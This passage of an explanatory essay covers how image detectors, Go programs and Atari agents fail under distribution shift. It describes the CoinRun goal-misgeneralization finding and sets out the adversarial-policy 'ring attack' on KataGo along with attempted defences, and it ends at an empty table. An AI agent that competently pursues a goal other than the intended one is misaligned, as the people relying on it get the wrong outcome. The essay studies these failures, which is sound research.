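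Researchers have proposed many more elaborate methods, but their advantage is doubtful. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced DomainBed, a suite for comparing domain generalisation methods under the same conditions, in their 2020 paper *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They found that ordinary training on the combined data from all the environments was hard to beat when done carefully.

The 2025 satellite benchmark compares detector designs and training sets rather than special training algorithms, so it doesn't settle whether newer methods do better. It does support training on varied data. When Al-Emadi and colleagues trained on two climate zones and tested on the third, all six detectors improved in every zone. Grounding DINO's score rose from 7.5 to 8.8 in the tropical zone, from 10.0 to 11.0 in the dry zone and from 7.1 to 9.3 in the temperate zone. Combining two zones also provides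 more training images, so some of the gain may come from quantity rather than variety. In the tropical and temperate zones, all six detectors still did better when trained on the test zone itself. In the dry zone, which had the smallest training set, Grounding DINO scored slightly higher when trained on the other two zones (11.0) than on the dry zone alone (10.8).

The benefit was much less consistent for hurricane damage. GLIP, another detector that can search from written descriptions, averaged 19.0 on Hurricane Florence after training on one other hurricane, and scored 30.7 after training on three others together. For Hurricane Harvey, the same change raised its score only from 7.0 to 7.8, perhaps because none of the other hurricanes resembled Harvey closely enough. The average for single hurricanes also includes poor choices of training data, so combining all three may help partly because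 the best one is always included.

In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) added variety to the training data by using generative AI to create labelled aerial images. They report improvements of 4–23% in average precision over training only on the original region. They also released datasets from Utah and New Zealand for testing whether vehicle detectors work in a different region.

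### Which changes do harm

Some unfamiliar conditions cause detectors little trouble. In 2021 a friend of Stanislav Fort suggested that a network trained on natural images would not cope with a green sky. Fort turned the sky green in a photograph of a car park at Stanford and on a poster for the film *The Martian*, then ran Mask R-CNN, a network that outlines objects, on both images. It still found the cars and the astronaut. On the green-sky poster, it also mistook part of the astronaut and his bag for a horse, with 47% confidence. It made the same mistake with 22% confidence when the sky was blue, so the unusual colour was probably not the only cause.

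Fort informally checked only a few images and reported no error rate. The results show that an impossible sky doesn't always make a network fail, but not how often it would.

The size of a change to an image is also a poor guide to how much it harms detection. Michaelis and colleagues compared how much each distortion altered an image's pixels with how much of its score Faster R-CNN kept. The correlation was weakly positive, at 0.45, so distortions that changed the pixels more tended to do slightly less harm. Fog and brightness changes alter the whole image but leave local patterns largely intact. Impulse noise drastically changes only a few pixels, but it disrupts those patterns and caused a severe drop in the score.

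Recolouring the sky does not change the cars. Sky colour is also unlikely to have been a useful shortcut in training, because people and cars both appear under skies of many colours. In the MSTAR images, however, the ground helped to predict the type of vehicle, and accuracy collapsed without it.

Snow can cause two problems for a detector. If it covers only the ground, it should harm only detectors that relied on the background, and more varied backgrounds in training could help. If it also covers the vehicle, it hides edges and markings that even a good detector needs. Engineers can test for the first problem before a drone leaves the desert by pasting images of desert vehicles onto pictures of snowy ground. To test for the second, they need pictures of vehicles covered in snow.

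## Go programs on boards of a different size

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19×19, and whoever occupies or surrounds more points wins. The rules are the same on a board of any size, so a change of size is a much simpler distribution shift than a move from desert to snow, where the objects, the light and the camera may all change together. Whether a program that can beat champions on the 19×19 board also works on other sizes depends on the program. AlphaGo Zero's network can't process a board of any other size. KataGo, a strong open-source program, usually works on other sizes unless the board is much larger than the ones it trained on.

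*AlphaViT* (Fujita, 2025) says that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, "fails even with small changes in board size". *Train on Small, Play the Large* (Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv, 2021) claims more broadly that machine-learning algorithms usually can't generalise well between board sizes. During AlphaGo's match against the champion Lee Sedol, a hobbyist, Pacey (2016), guessed that a computer might lose to the best humans on a board much larger than 19×19. He built on another commenter's guess that the program hadn't searched deeply enough in one of the games, so he was concerned about the difficulty of large boards rather than a mismatch with the training data. It is unclear whether DeepMind ever tried AlphaGo on another board size.

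A Go network can fail on a board of a different size because it is unable to run, like a classifier given a thermal image with too few input values. It can also run but choose bad moves. Only the bad moves are evidence of what the network has learned.

### Why AlphaGo Zero cannot run on a 21×21 board

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned by self-play, meaning that it trained on games against itself. For each position, its neural network outputs a policy, which gives every possible move a probability, and a value, which estimates who will win. Monte Carlo tree search uses both to look ahead, repeatedly extending a tree of possible continuations and favouring moves with high probabilities and good values. Each extension is called a simulation, playout or visit, and after a set number of them the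 program normally plays the move it has explored most.

Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college, describe the network layer by layer. Most of it is a long stack of convolutions, which produces 256 numbers for each of the board's 361 points. The part that turns these numbers into move probabilities, called the policy head, works as follows:

1. A small convolution reduces the 256 numbers at each point to two, which makes 2 × 361 = 722 numbers.
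2. Two further operations rescale these numbers and set the negative ones to zero. There are still 722.
3. A fully connected layer calculates 362 outputs, one for each point and one for passing. Each output is a weighted sum of all 722 inputs, so the layer has 722 × 362 = 261,364 weights.

A 21×21 board has 441 points, so step 1 produces 882 numbers and the player has 442 possible moves. Step 3 would need 882 × 442 = 389,844 weights, which is 128,480 more than the trained network has, so the software stops with an error. Engineers also cannot just rescale the existing weights to fit the larger board, because each weight links a specific point to a specific move, and training never set a weight for a point on the 20th line.

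On a 9×9 board the layer has too many weights, because there are only 162 inputs and 82 moves. Engineers could fill the missing inputs with zeros and ignore the extra moves. The network would then run, but would process the position as a mostly blank 19×19 board.

AlphaZero's Go network is also limited to one board size. The AlphaZero paper, as quoted by Shawul in *A0 policy head ambiguity*, describes a policy head that ends in a linear layer of size 362 for Go but in a convolution for chess and shogi. A convolution works on a board of any size, so the fixed layer was a design choice. Fujita points out that the value head also needs an input of fixed size, so an engineer would have to replace both heads to use a different board size.

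These fixed layers are a small part of the network. According to the passage Shawul quotes, AlphaZero has 19 blocks of two convolutions each. A 3×3 convolution with 256 input and 256 output channels has 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 weights, so the 38 convolutions have about 22.4 million, all of which could be used on a 21×21 board. AlphaGo Zero's 261,364 policy weights are about 1% of that. AlphaZero's failure on a new board size therefore doesn't show whether the convolutions learned anything useful for larger boards.

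The arithmetic also doesn't apply directly to the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, because it used separate networks to choose moves and to predict the winner.

### Networks that fit any board

A 3×3 convolution calculates a new value for each point from that point and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. On a larger board, it repeats this calculation at more points. AlphaZero's fully connected layers restrict it to one board size, although Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv attribute the restriction to its convolutional network.

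If the policy head also ends in a convolution, it gives one score per point on any board. The value is harder because the network has to reduce the whole board to a single estimate. KataGo, introduced in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), does this by pooling. For each channel, it calculates the mean over the board, the mean scaled by the board's width, and the maximum. With 32 channels this makes 96 numbers, whether the board has 81 points or 361, so a fully connected layer can take them as input.

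The scaled mean matters because the same share of the points gives a different margin on boards of different sizes. If Black holds 55% of the points and White 45%, Black leads by about 8 points on a 9×9 board and by 36 on a 19×19 board. White typically receives 7.5 points for playing second, so Black barely wins the small game and wins the large one easily. The plain mean is the same in both positions, but the scaled mean differs.

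Training on several sizes at once is difficult because graphics processors handle a batch of boards as one rectangular block of numbers. The usual solution is masking, in which the software places each small board inside a grid of the largest size and adds a second grid, the mask, with a one at every real point and a zero elsewhere. The software multiplies each layer's output by the mask, so that values outside the board don't affect the next layer, and averages only over real points. If a channel equals 1 everywhere on a 9×9 board, its average over the full 19×19 grid would be 81/361, or 0.22, while the masked average is 1. Masking lets a single KataGo network learn many sizes. Wu notes that almost all the major reproductions of AlphaZero in Go hard-coded a fixed board size.

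Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv use a graph network instead. Each point of the board is a node that holds a list of numbers, h, and has links to the points directly beside, above and below it. In each layer, node k updates its list:

new h_k = f( (1 + ε) h_k + Σ h_j )

where the sum runs over the neighbours j, ε is a single number and f is a small neural network. Every node uses the same f, so the number of weights doesn't depend on the number of nodes. Their network has only three such layers, so information could normally travel just three points, far less than the 19 steps from one side of a 20×20 board to the other. They therefore add an extra node with a link to every point, which puts any two points within two steps of each other.

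Fujita replaces the convolutional blocks with a vision transformer, which treats the area around each point as one item in a list and can compare every item with every other. The list can have any length. The network also learns a grid of numbers that represent each item's position, and the software stretches or shrinks this grid to fit the board.

### What a larger board changes

A network that can run on a new board size may still play badly, because the positions differ from those in training. On a 9×9 board, 32 of the 81 points, or 40%, lie on the edge, compared with 20% on a 19×19 board and 13% on a 29×29 board. Edges matter in Go because a player needs fewer stones to surround territory beside them. Players therefore usually open in the corners, then extend along the sides. On a larger board, they have to weigh those moves against a much bigger centre.

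Larger boards also have points farther from the edge. The centre of a 19×19 board is on the tenth line, so a network trained on boards up to that size has never processed a point on the eleventh. A 29×29 board has 81 points on the eleventh line or deeper. Reweighting the old examples can't supply these points, just as it can't add snow to a desert dataset.

Fights can also spread across more of the board than the network's convolutions cover. In a network with six blocks of two 3×3 convolutions, information travels about 12 points, but a 19×19 board is 18 steps across. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page of specially trained networks, one such six-block network has too few layers to take in the whole board at once and may be unusually weak when very large groups are at stake. Pooling carries some information across the board, but only as averages and maximums, which omit the stones'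 exact positions.

### From small boards to large ones

In *A Scalable Machine Learning Approach to Go* (2006), Wu and Baldi trained a network on 3,166 games, most of them between amateurs, on 9×9 boards. The network had about 6,000 weights and estimated the probability that Black would own each point at the end of the game. To choose a move, their program looked only one move ahead, comparing the total territory the network predicted after each legal move.

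On the 19×19 board, Wu and Baldi measured the probability the program gave to moves that professionals had made around the 80th move of their games, rather than having it play opponents. The average was 1 in 15, compared with 1 in 281 for random choice and 1 in 194 for the better of two earlier systems. On 9×9 boards the program gave human moves an average probability of 1 in 7, compared with 1 in 62 for random choice. Its advantage over random choice was about 19 times on the larger board, up from about 9 times on the smaller one.

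This is good evidence that local knowledge of territory carries over to larger boards, but weak evidence about playing strength, because a program can often agree with professionals and still lose through an occasional terrible move. Wu and Baldi also had no 19×19-trained network for comparison. Training time grew with the fourth power of the board's width, so a 19×19 network would have needed about 20 weeks, compared with one week for their 9×9 network. Networks they trained by self-play on 5×5 and 7×7 boards played rather weakly on larger ones.

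In *A Transferable Neural Network for Hex* (2018), Gao, Yan and colleagues tested transfer in full games of Hex rather than Go. Hex players try to connect two opposite sides of a board of hexagons. The researchers trained one network on 9×9 games and another on 13×13 games, then combined each with tree search. Each played against MoHex 2.0, an established Hex program, with both sides using 10,000 simulations per move. The table gives the networks' win rates at the end of training. In the middle column, the network only suggests moves, and MoHex 2.0's own method evaluates the positions.

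| Board | Trained on 9×9 | Trained on 9×9, suggesting moves only | Trained on 13×13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 72.8% | 68.5% | 67.9% |
| 10×10 | 77.5% | 70.5% | 72.5% |
| 11×11 | 65.7% | 70.7% | 76.4% |
| 12×12 | 58.0% | 67.4% | 75.7% |
| 13×13 | 54.1% | 63.5% | 74.9% |

The 13×13 network lost little or no strength on smaller boards. The 9×9 network did well one size up but worse on larger boards, and on the 13×13 board its win rate was 21 percentage points lower than that of the network trained there. Gao and colleagues count its 54.1% win rate there as a victory over MoHex 2.0, but the match had only 338 games, so the 95% confidence interval is about 49% to 59%. At all eight checkpoints they tested from before epoch 90, the same network lost most of its 13×13 games.

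The middle column shows that on boards of 11×11 and larger, the program did better without the network's evaluations, so the network's move suggestions had transferred better than its predictions of who was winning. When Gao and colleagues continued to train the 9×9 network on 13×13 games, it reached a 72.4% win rate after 10 passes through the data, while a network that started from random weights needed more than 40.

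Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv report much better results for their graph network, Scalable AlphaZero. They trained it for about three days on Othello boards up to 8×8 and Gomoku boards up to 9×9 (the first player to get five stones in a row wins Gomoku). Using 100 simulations per move, it scored 85% on a 16×16 Othello board and 80% on a 17×17 Gomoku board against a greedy opponent, which chose its moves by a simple hand-written rule. On boards up to about 20×20, it won more than 75% of its games against this opponent.

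They also played it against versions of AlphaZero that had trained for about ten times as long on the large board itself. It scored 54% in 16×16 Othello, 84% in 20×20 Othello and 100% in Gomoku on both 17×17 and 19×19 boards. These opponents were much weaker than DeepMind's AlphaZero, with a shallower network and far less computing power. After nearly a month of training, they won only about 80% of their games against the greedy player. Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv acknowledge that the version trained on 19×19 Gomoku played poorly.

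The more informative comparison is with their own network trained directly on the large board for the same three days. It scored only 32% against the greedy player in Othello and 34% in Gomoku. Training on small boards was better preparation for the large board than training on the large board itself, presumably because games on small boards are shorter and the program can learn from many more of them. When training time is limited, matching the training distribution to the conditions of use isn't always best.

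How well a small-board network transfers also depends on the game. One method applies a small convolutional network, trained on small boards, to every small window of the large board and averages its suggestions. Against AlphaZero, this method scored 10% in 16×16 Othello and 74% in 17×17 Gomoku. The five stones in a row needed to win at Gomoku fit inside a small window, while one move in Othello can flip a line of pieces across the whole board. Go has both local and long-range fights, so neither result predicts how well a Go program would transfer.

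Their test in Go was small. A network trained for three days on boards up to 9×9 won 68% of its games against their AlphaZero on the 9×9 board and 77.5% on the 15×15 board. They had too little computing power to train a 19×19 opponent.

Fujita tested transfer in both directions, using three games with two board sizes each. Every program played in 50 round-robin tournaments, from which he calculated Elo ratings. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is 76% for a 200-point lead. The opponents were AlphaZero trained on the board size being tested, tree search without a network at 100 and 400 simulations per move, a conventional search program and a random player. The table gives the ratings of the basic AlphaViT network, which uses the same kind of tree search as AlphaZero.

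| Game and board | Trained on this size | Trained on the other size | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect 4, 7×6 | 1,846 | 1,202 | 644 |
| Gomoku, 9×9 | 1,966 | 1,553 | 413 |
| Othello, 8×8 | 2,017 | 1,482 | 535 |
| Connect 4, 5×4 | 1,751 | 1,517 | 234 |
| Gomoku, 6×6 | 1,764 | 1,645 | 119 |
| Othello, 6×6 | 1,963 | 1,819 | 144 |

As in Hex, networks lost much more strength when moved to a larger board than to a smaller one. A loss of 644 points means an expected score of about 2% against the network trained on that size. On the large Connect 4 board, the network trained on the small one rated below plain tree search with 100 simulations. In Gomoku and Othello, the small-board networks also lost a lot of strength but still rated above every opponent without a neural network.

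Fujita also trained one network on the large boards of all three games. On the small Gomoku board, it rated about the same as the network trained on large-board Gomoku alone, but on the small Othello board it rated 1,090, compared with 1,819 for the network trained on large-board Othello alone. Training on more games doesn't necessarily help when the network needs practice with different board sizes.

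### KataGo beyond 19×19

KataGo is the best evidence on the original claim, because it plays Go at a superhuman level and can run on boards of other sizes. In April 2020 Wu, who posts online as lightvector, announced a version for boards up to 29×29 in *KataGo V1.3* (lightvector, 2020). Wu gives the training range as 7×7 to 19×19 in the forum thread *Large board go (21x21 and up)*, although the release notes mention only 9×9 to 19×19. Wu had earlier estimated that only about half of the training games were on the full-sized board.

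KataGo's release notes, *Bigger board sizes (just for fun)*, describe the networks as mostly still "very, very strong" on these boards, although they were not trained on them. The notes warn that the networks will probably play better on 21×21 and 23×23 than on 27×27 and 29×29, and that they may misjudge the score or the survival of extremely large groups. These were informal impressions. The developer adds in the forum thread that the networks' output finally becomes "really crazy" on boards of 40×40 to 60×60.

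Measurements came five years later from a hobbyist who had trained a KataGo network on boards up to 50×50, using three graphics cards for more than a year. Friday9i reported in *Game programs for boards more than 19x19* (2025) that the new network played matches of about 400 games against a standard KataGo network, with both using 1,000 visits per move. The last column below is the share of the board's points deeper than the tenth line, where the standard network had no training.

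| Board | Large-board network's lead in Elo | Standard network's expected score | Points deeper than the tenth line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19×19 | about 25 | 46% | 0% |
| 25×25 | about 200 | 24% | 4% |
| 29×29 | about 600 | 3% | 10% |

On the 29×29 board, the standard network won only nine of 405 games and drew one, although the release notes had described its play on such boards as very strong. The two findings are compatible, because the standard network may play well enough to beat any human at that size and still lose nearly every game to a network trained on it.

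Elo differences may also exaggerate how fast play gets worse as the board grows. A game on a larger board has more moves, so the same advantage per move makes the stronger network more likely to win. The results also come from the person who trained the new network, and no one else seems to have repeated them.

Friday9i found that the standard network played strongly on boards up to 25×25. From there up to 30×30, it occasionally passed too early or played pointless moves on the first line. Between 30×30 and 40×40 these errors were frequent, and above 40×40 someone had to supervise the network almost constantly to keep it from making major mistakes or stopping play. According to the KataGo project, the official networks also start to behave nonsensically on boards more than 30 points wide.

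The standard network played quite well on a 7×50 board, even though that board is far longer than any in its training. The board has only 350 points, slightly fewer than a 19×19 board, and none is beyond the fourth line. This suggests that length alone doesn't cause the trouble. The cause could be points far from any edge, which make up 36% of a 50×50 board, or the total number of points, which distorts the pooled averages and the score. Tests on 15×60 boards could help separate these two explanations, since those boards have 900 points but none beyond the eighth line.

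Training on large boards removed most of the errors. On boards wider than 37 points, the new network still made small mistakes in the score, and on boards larger than 40×40 it sometimes left neutral points unfilled at the end of the game.

### Which programs fail, and how people compare

The claim that any change of board size stops the program is literally true of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and the many copies that kept their fixed layers. It does not hold for KataGo on boards up to about 25×25. For networks that can run on any size, the size and direction of the change matter most. Moving to a smaller board usually does little harm, a slightly larger one is manageable, and play can collapse on a board twice as wide.

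However, a network designed to handle different board sizes doesn't necessarily play well on all of them. KataGo's developers trained one network for several more months on 9×9 positions alone. It is probably among the strongest for that size, but they warn users not to expect it to play well on others, because it will have lost the ability to evaluate them. It has the same kind of layers as the standard networks and differs only in its training. KataGo has also lost games on the standard board, where it is strong, to opponents who led it into unfamiliar positions.

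Wu and Baldi describe how human beginners also typically start on 9×9 boards and then transfer their knowledge to 19×19. Someone who has played only on 9×9 knows how to capture stones and keep a group alive, but still has to learn full-board openings and when to leave one fight for another. An experienced 19×19 player would probably beat that person easily, much as the 13×13 Hex network outperformed the 9×9 one. Some loss of strength on a larger board is therefore normal and doesn't by itself make a program brittle.

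A professional on a 35×35 board might be unsure how much the centre is worth, but would know that the game wasn't over while large areas were still open. KataGo is brittle on very large boards by that standard, because it passes in such positions. It is less clear whether it is brittle on 25×25 and 29×29 boards, because the published matches are between programs. If professionals with no large-board experience needed the same number of handicap stones against KataGo on 29×29 as on 19×19, it would have handled the change about as well as they had.

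## Unfamiliar situations in familiar games: Atari and Go

A game-playing program can fail on its usual board, under the usual rules, if play reaches a situation that rarely or never arose in training. The simplest examples come from Atari video games in which researchers changed only one object or colour. In Go, opponents have beaten KataGo on the standard 19×19 board by steering it into positions it evaluates incorrectly.

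### Breakout with a higher paddle

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. A program, which researchers call an agent, can learn the game by reinforcement learning. It tries actions and adjusts its parameters to make the ones that led to points more likely.

Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained agents on ordinary Breakout with A3C, a leading reinforcement-learning method at the time. They tested the agents on altered versions without further training. One version had the paddle a few pixels higher, and another had a wall in the middle of the screen that the player had to aim around. The ball moved as before, and bricks still earned points.

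With the higher paddle, A3C averaged 0.6 points per game. When it also received labels marking the bricks, the ball, the walls and the parts of the paddle, it averaged 11.1. The researchers' own program, the Schema Network, averaged 41.4. With the wall, A3C scored 9.6 without the labels and 8.0 with them, and the Schema Network scored 35.2.

These scores don't show how much moving the paddle hurt A3C's play, because Kansky and colleagues give no score for it on ordinary Breakout. A3C may have played the ordinary game poorly too, since it trained on only 200,000 frames, and even the averages reported for it come from the best two of five training attempts.

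A3C learns which action to take for each kind of picture, and a higher paddle changes the picture. The Schema Network instead learns small rules of cause and effect about neighbouring objects, such as what happens when a ball hits a paddle. It then searches for actions that the rules predict will earn points. The rules describe objects relative to each other, so they still hold when the paddle is higher. However, the Schema Network depends on other software to pick out the objects, and it has been tested only on a simplified game with no randomness.

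Another test leaves less doubt about A3C's training. Kansky and colleagues trained both programs until they stopped improving on a version with randomly placed bricks, in which six colours earned a point and two lost one. In the test, the point-earning bricks filled one half of the wall and the point-losing bricks filled the other. The Schema Network aimed for the point-earning half and averaged 5.8 points. A3C favoured neither half and averaged −3.8 points from the image alone and 1.6 with the labels.

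### Atari games made easier

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered games by overwriting values in the emulated console's memory while the game ran. The changes mostly made the games easier or affected only their appearance, so that a drop in score could not be explained by a harder game. Most of the agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games and scored highly on them.

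The table gives scores for agents trained with PPO and IMPALA, two common methods. Each score is the average of the middle half of the results, which reduces the effect of unusually good or bad games.

| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, changed | IMPALA, original | IMPALA, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, all bricks red | 391 | 413 | 303 | 247 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 391 | 4 | 303 | 76 |
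| Boxing, player's boxer red | 99 | −1 | 94 | −3 |
| Pong, opponent stands still after returning the ball | 18 | −15 | 9 | 6 |
| Space Invaders, shields three pixels to the right | 1,406 | 1,158 | 11,514 | 8,252 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 | 0 | 6,244 | 0 |
| Star Gunner, flying enemies stand still | 29,288 | 4,244 | 166,881 | 878,106 |

Recolouring the bricks in Breakout did little harm, but recolouring the paddle and ball left the PPO agent almost unable to play. The software converts each frame to greyscale before the PPO network receives it, so the network received the new colours only as different shades of grey. Some agents did much better on an easier game, as IMPALA did in Star Gunner.

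In Pong, the agent fails because it relies on a shortcut. The computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height closely matches the ball's. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that agents used the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. When the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent, the PPO agent misses the ball, even though it is just as visible as before. A common type of diagnostic picture, which highlights the parts of the image that affect the agent's decision, would not have revealed the problem. It highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected for an agent that was tracking the ball.

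To compare the agents with people, Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 volunteers online. Each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and a changed version for another 15. The volunteers' average scores were higher in the changed version for 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that constantly chased the player, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it replaced the maze. IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games, and the other methods lost more.

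This is good evidence of brittleness, though the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers chose games and changes that most agents were already known to handle badly. The volunteers always played the changed version last, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. The measure also favours beginners. It subtracts a random player's score from each result and then calculates the percentage change:

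change = (score on changed game − score on original) / score on original

A beginner whose score rises from 2 points above random play to 6 has gained 200%. An agent already close to the maximum score can gain almost nothing but can still lose 100%.

The zeros in Kangaroo have a different explanation from those in Breakout. The player is a mother kangaroo who earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching her joey. Without monkeys, she has a safe path to the joey but can't earn points by punching. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned to fight rather than to rescue the joey. If so, the agents may have kept their skills and scored zero only because there were no monkeys to fight.

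Agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of an image coped well with new colours, as expected. They still lost much of their score in most games where the researchers changed how something behaved.

### New levels and a moved coin

Each Atari agent practised on a single version of its game. To test whether more variety would help, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a game called CoinRun. The player's character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past deadly obstacles to a coin at the far right. A computer generates the levels, so researchers can have as many as they like.

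They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, then tested them on new levels from the same generator. With fewer than about 4,000 training levels, the agents did much better on levels they had practised than on new ones. The gap shrank with more levels but was still noticeable at 16,000. Agents that played a new level in every game, around 2 million in all, did best on the test. All the agents trained for the same number of steps, so this improvement came from variety, not extra practice.

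Cobbe and colleagues also found that a deeper network helped, and so did blanking out random patches of the image during training. Forcing the agent to take occasional random actions helped more than any of the standard remedies for overfitting that they tried.

The training and test levels come from the same distribution, so this experiment measures overfitting rather than a response to distribution shift. Every level has the coin at the right-hand end, so an agent could get a perfect test score by running to the end and ignoring the coin.

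*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that was trained on ordinary CoinRun levels and then tested with the coin in a random place it could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

The researchers distinguish two ways to miss the coin. An agent that dies or gets stuck has lost its skill, while one that reaches the end without the coin has kept its skill but is pursuing the wrong goal. Both failures score nothing, but the second could do more damage, because a stuck agent does little while one with the wrong goal can go on acting competently towards it.

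Counting coins can also make the failure look like partial success, because an agent can collect a coin by accident on its way to the end of the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.5%. The researchers suggest that the standard agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

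During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent had no reason to prefer the coin to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment that separated the two by varying the coin's position during training, but only within the rightmost 20% of the level. This was enough for the agent to learn to collect coins anywhere in the level, which it had not learned from 100,000 levels with the coin in the same place.

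This remedy requires someone to notice in advance that the coin is always at the end. The *CoinRun* paper instead proposes an agent that keeps learning in the new levels, without receiving any reward there. In one situation where the standard agent stayed stuck, this agent went back for the coin. This approach is a form of domain adaptation, and it works only if the agent can practise in the new conditions before its mistakes matter.

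### Positions that self-play leaves out

KataGo's training looks like good protection against such gaps, since the program has played an enormous number of different games. It learns by self-play, with the same network guiding the tree search for both sides. Afterwards, training adjusts the network to bring its suggested moves closer to those the search chose and its estimate of the winner closer to the result.

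Certain idealised forms of self-play provably approach a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Intuitively, a player who always faces itself will eventually find and correct any weakness. But Go has around 10^172 possible positions, and KataGo trains only on the tiny fraction that come up when it plays itself.

If the network wrongly estimates that a certain kind of group is safe, the group's owner won't defend it, and the opponent, which uses the same network, won't attack it. The group usually survives, so the result of the game doesn't correct the error in training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suggest this kind of explanation for the weakness in KataGo, though they haven't tested it directly.

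The groups that KataGo misjudged were large rings of stones. In the forum thread *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer, Wu, estimates that a large ring whose safety is in doubt occurs naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. Even if KataGo lost all of those games because of the ring, they would make up less than one game in a thousand. A held-out test on 1,000 of its own games would probably contain at most one such game. An opponent who deliberately builds a ring can create the situation in nearly every game, so the deployment distribution depends on what the opponent knows.

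### The ring attack

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found the weakness by training a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo:

1. The adversary starts with random parameters and plays games against a fixed copy of KataGo.
2. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. It learns only from its own moves, so it doesn't simply learn to imitate KataGo.
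4. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to a later version of KataGo or one that searches more deeply.

The first adversary won by exploiting KataGo's tendency to pass too early when it played without search. The pass ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules in use. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the corrected program. They trained a new adversary against this version, and it learned to attack rings of stones.

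In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all of its liberties, the empty points next to it. In the attack, the adversary first builds a small group inside KataGo's territory, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The adversary then loosely surrounds the ring from outside and starts to fill its liberties. KataGo could usually save the ring but plays elsewhere, and the adversary captures all of it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until a move or so before the capture.

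With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, yet the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. Giving KataGo more time helped somewhat. The adversary won 82% of 50 games at a million visits per move and 72% of 50 at 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. With only 50 games, the 95% confidence interval for the 72% win rate is about 58% to 84%.

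The adversary loses to amateurs, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

People can carry out the same attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Playing without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a professional a win against anyone. Gary Marcus, in *David beats Go-liath*, cites a 2023 Financial Times report that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top program.

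Other Go programs have the same weakness. The adversary trained only against KataGo, but it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. By the Elo formula, a player who wins 3.5% of games is about 576 points weaker than the opponent. A player rated 576 points below a program stronger than any human would be a top professional, yet this adversary loses to beginners. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero by hand.

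### How KataGo may miscount liberties

Wu's explanation starts with the 3×3 convolution, which combines only neighbouring points, so information about a distant liberty has to pass from stone to stone. The network could count a group's liberties by passing a running total along the group in one direction and adding each stone's own liberties to it.

This method gives the right answer on a line of stones, where the total at a middle stone is the sum of the liberties to its east and those to its west. On a ring, the two directions meet, so the same liberties can be added from both sides, and a ring with six liberties can be counted as having twelve. If the adversary's nearby stones have eight liberties, KataGo has to defend a ring with six at once, whereas it could safely play elsewhere if the ring had twelve, because the ring would win the race to capture.

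Small rings cause no trouble. They are extremely common, and a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape. A method that also worked for large rings would be more complicated, and Wu thinks large rings were too rare for training to favour it.

The best evidence for Wu's account comes from editing positions. In many positions that KataGo misjudged, breaking the ring corrected its estimate, even if the inner group was still surrounded and the rest of the fight stayed the same. Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal values for two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without. The values were similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed sharply in layer 26. This suggests where the network distinguishes rings, but not what it calculates. Wu is more than 70% confident in the general explanation, that a convolutional network had too few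 examples of rings to learn from.

### Attempts at defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began running 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring already on the board. This worked well against the original adversary, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo that used just 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new versions, it won 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing rings.

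Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the developers' own training on ring positions, which had since expanded. The second was nine rounds of alternating training, in which they trained KataGo against an adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutions with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. They trained this version from scratch by self-play and estimate that it plays at the level of the best humans when it searches deeply.

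In each case, they trained new adversaries against the finished program. The table gives some of the results.

| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
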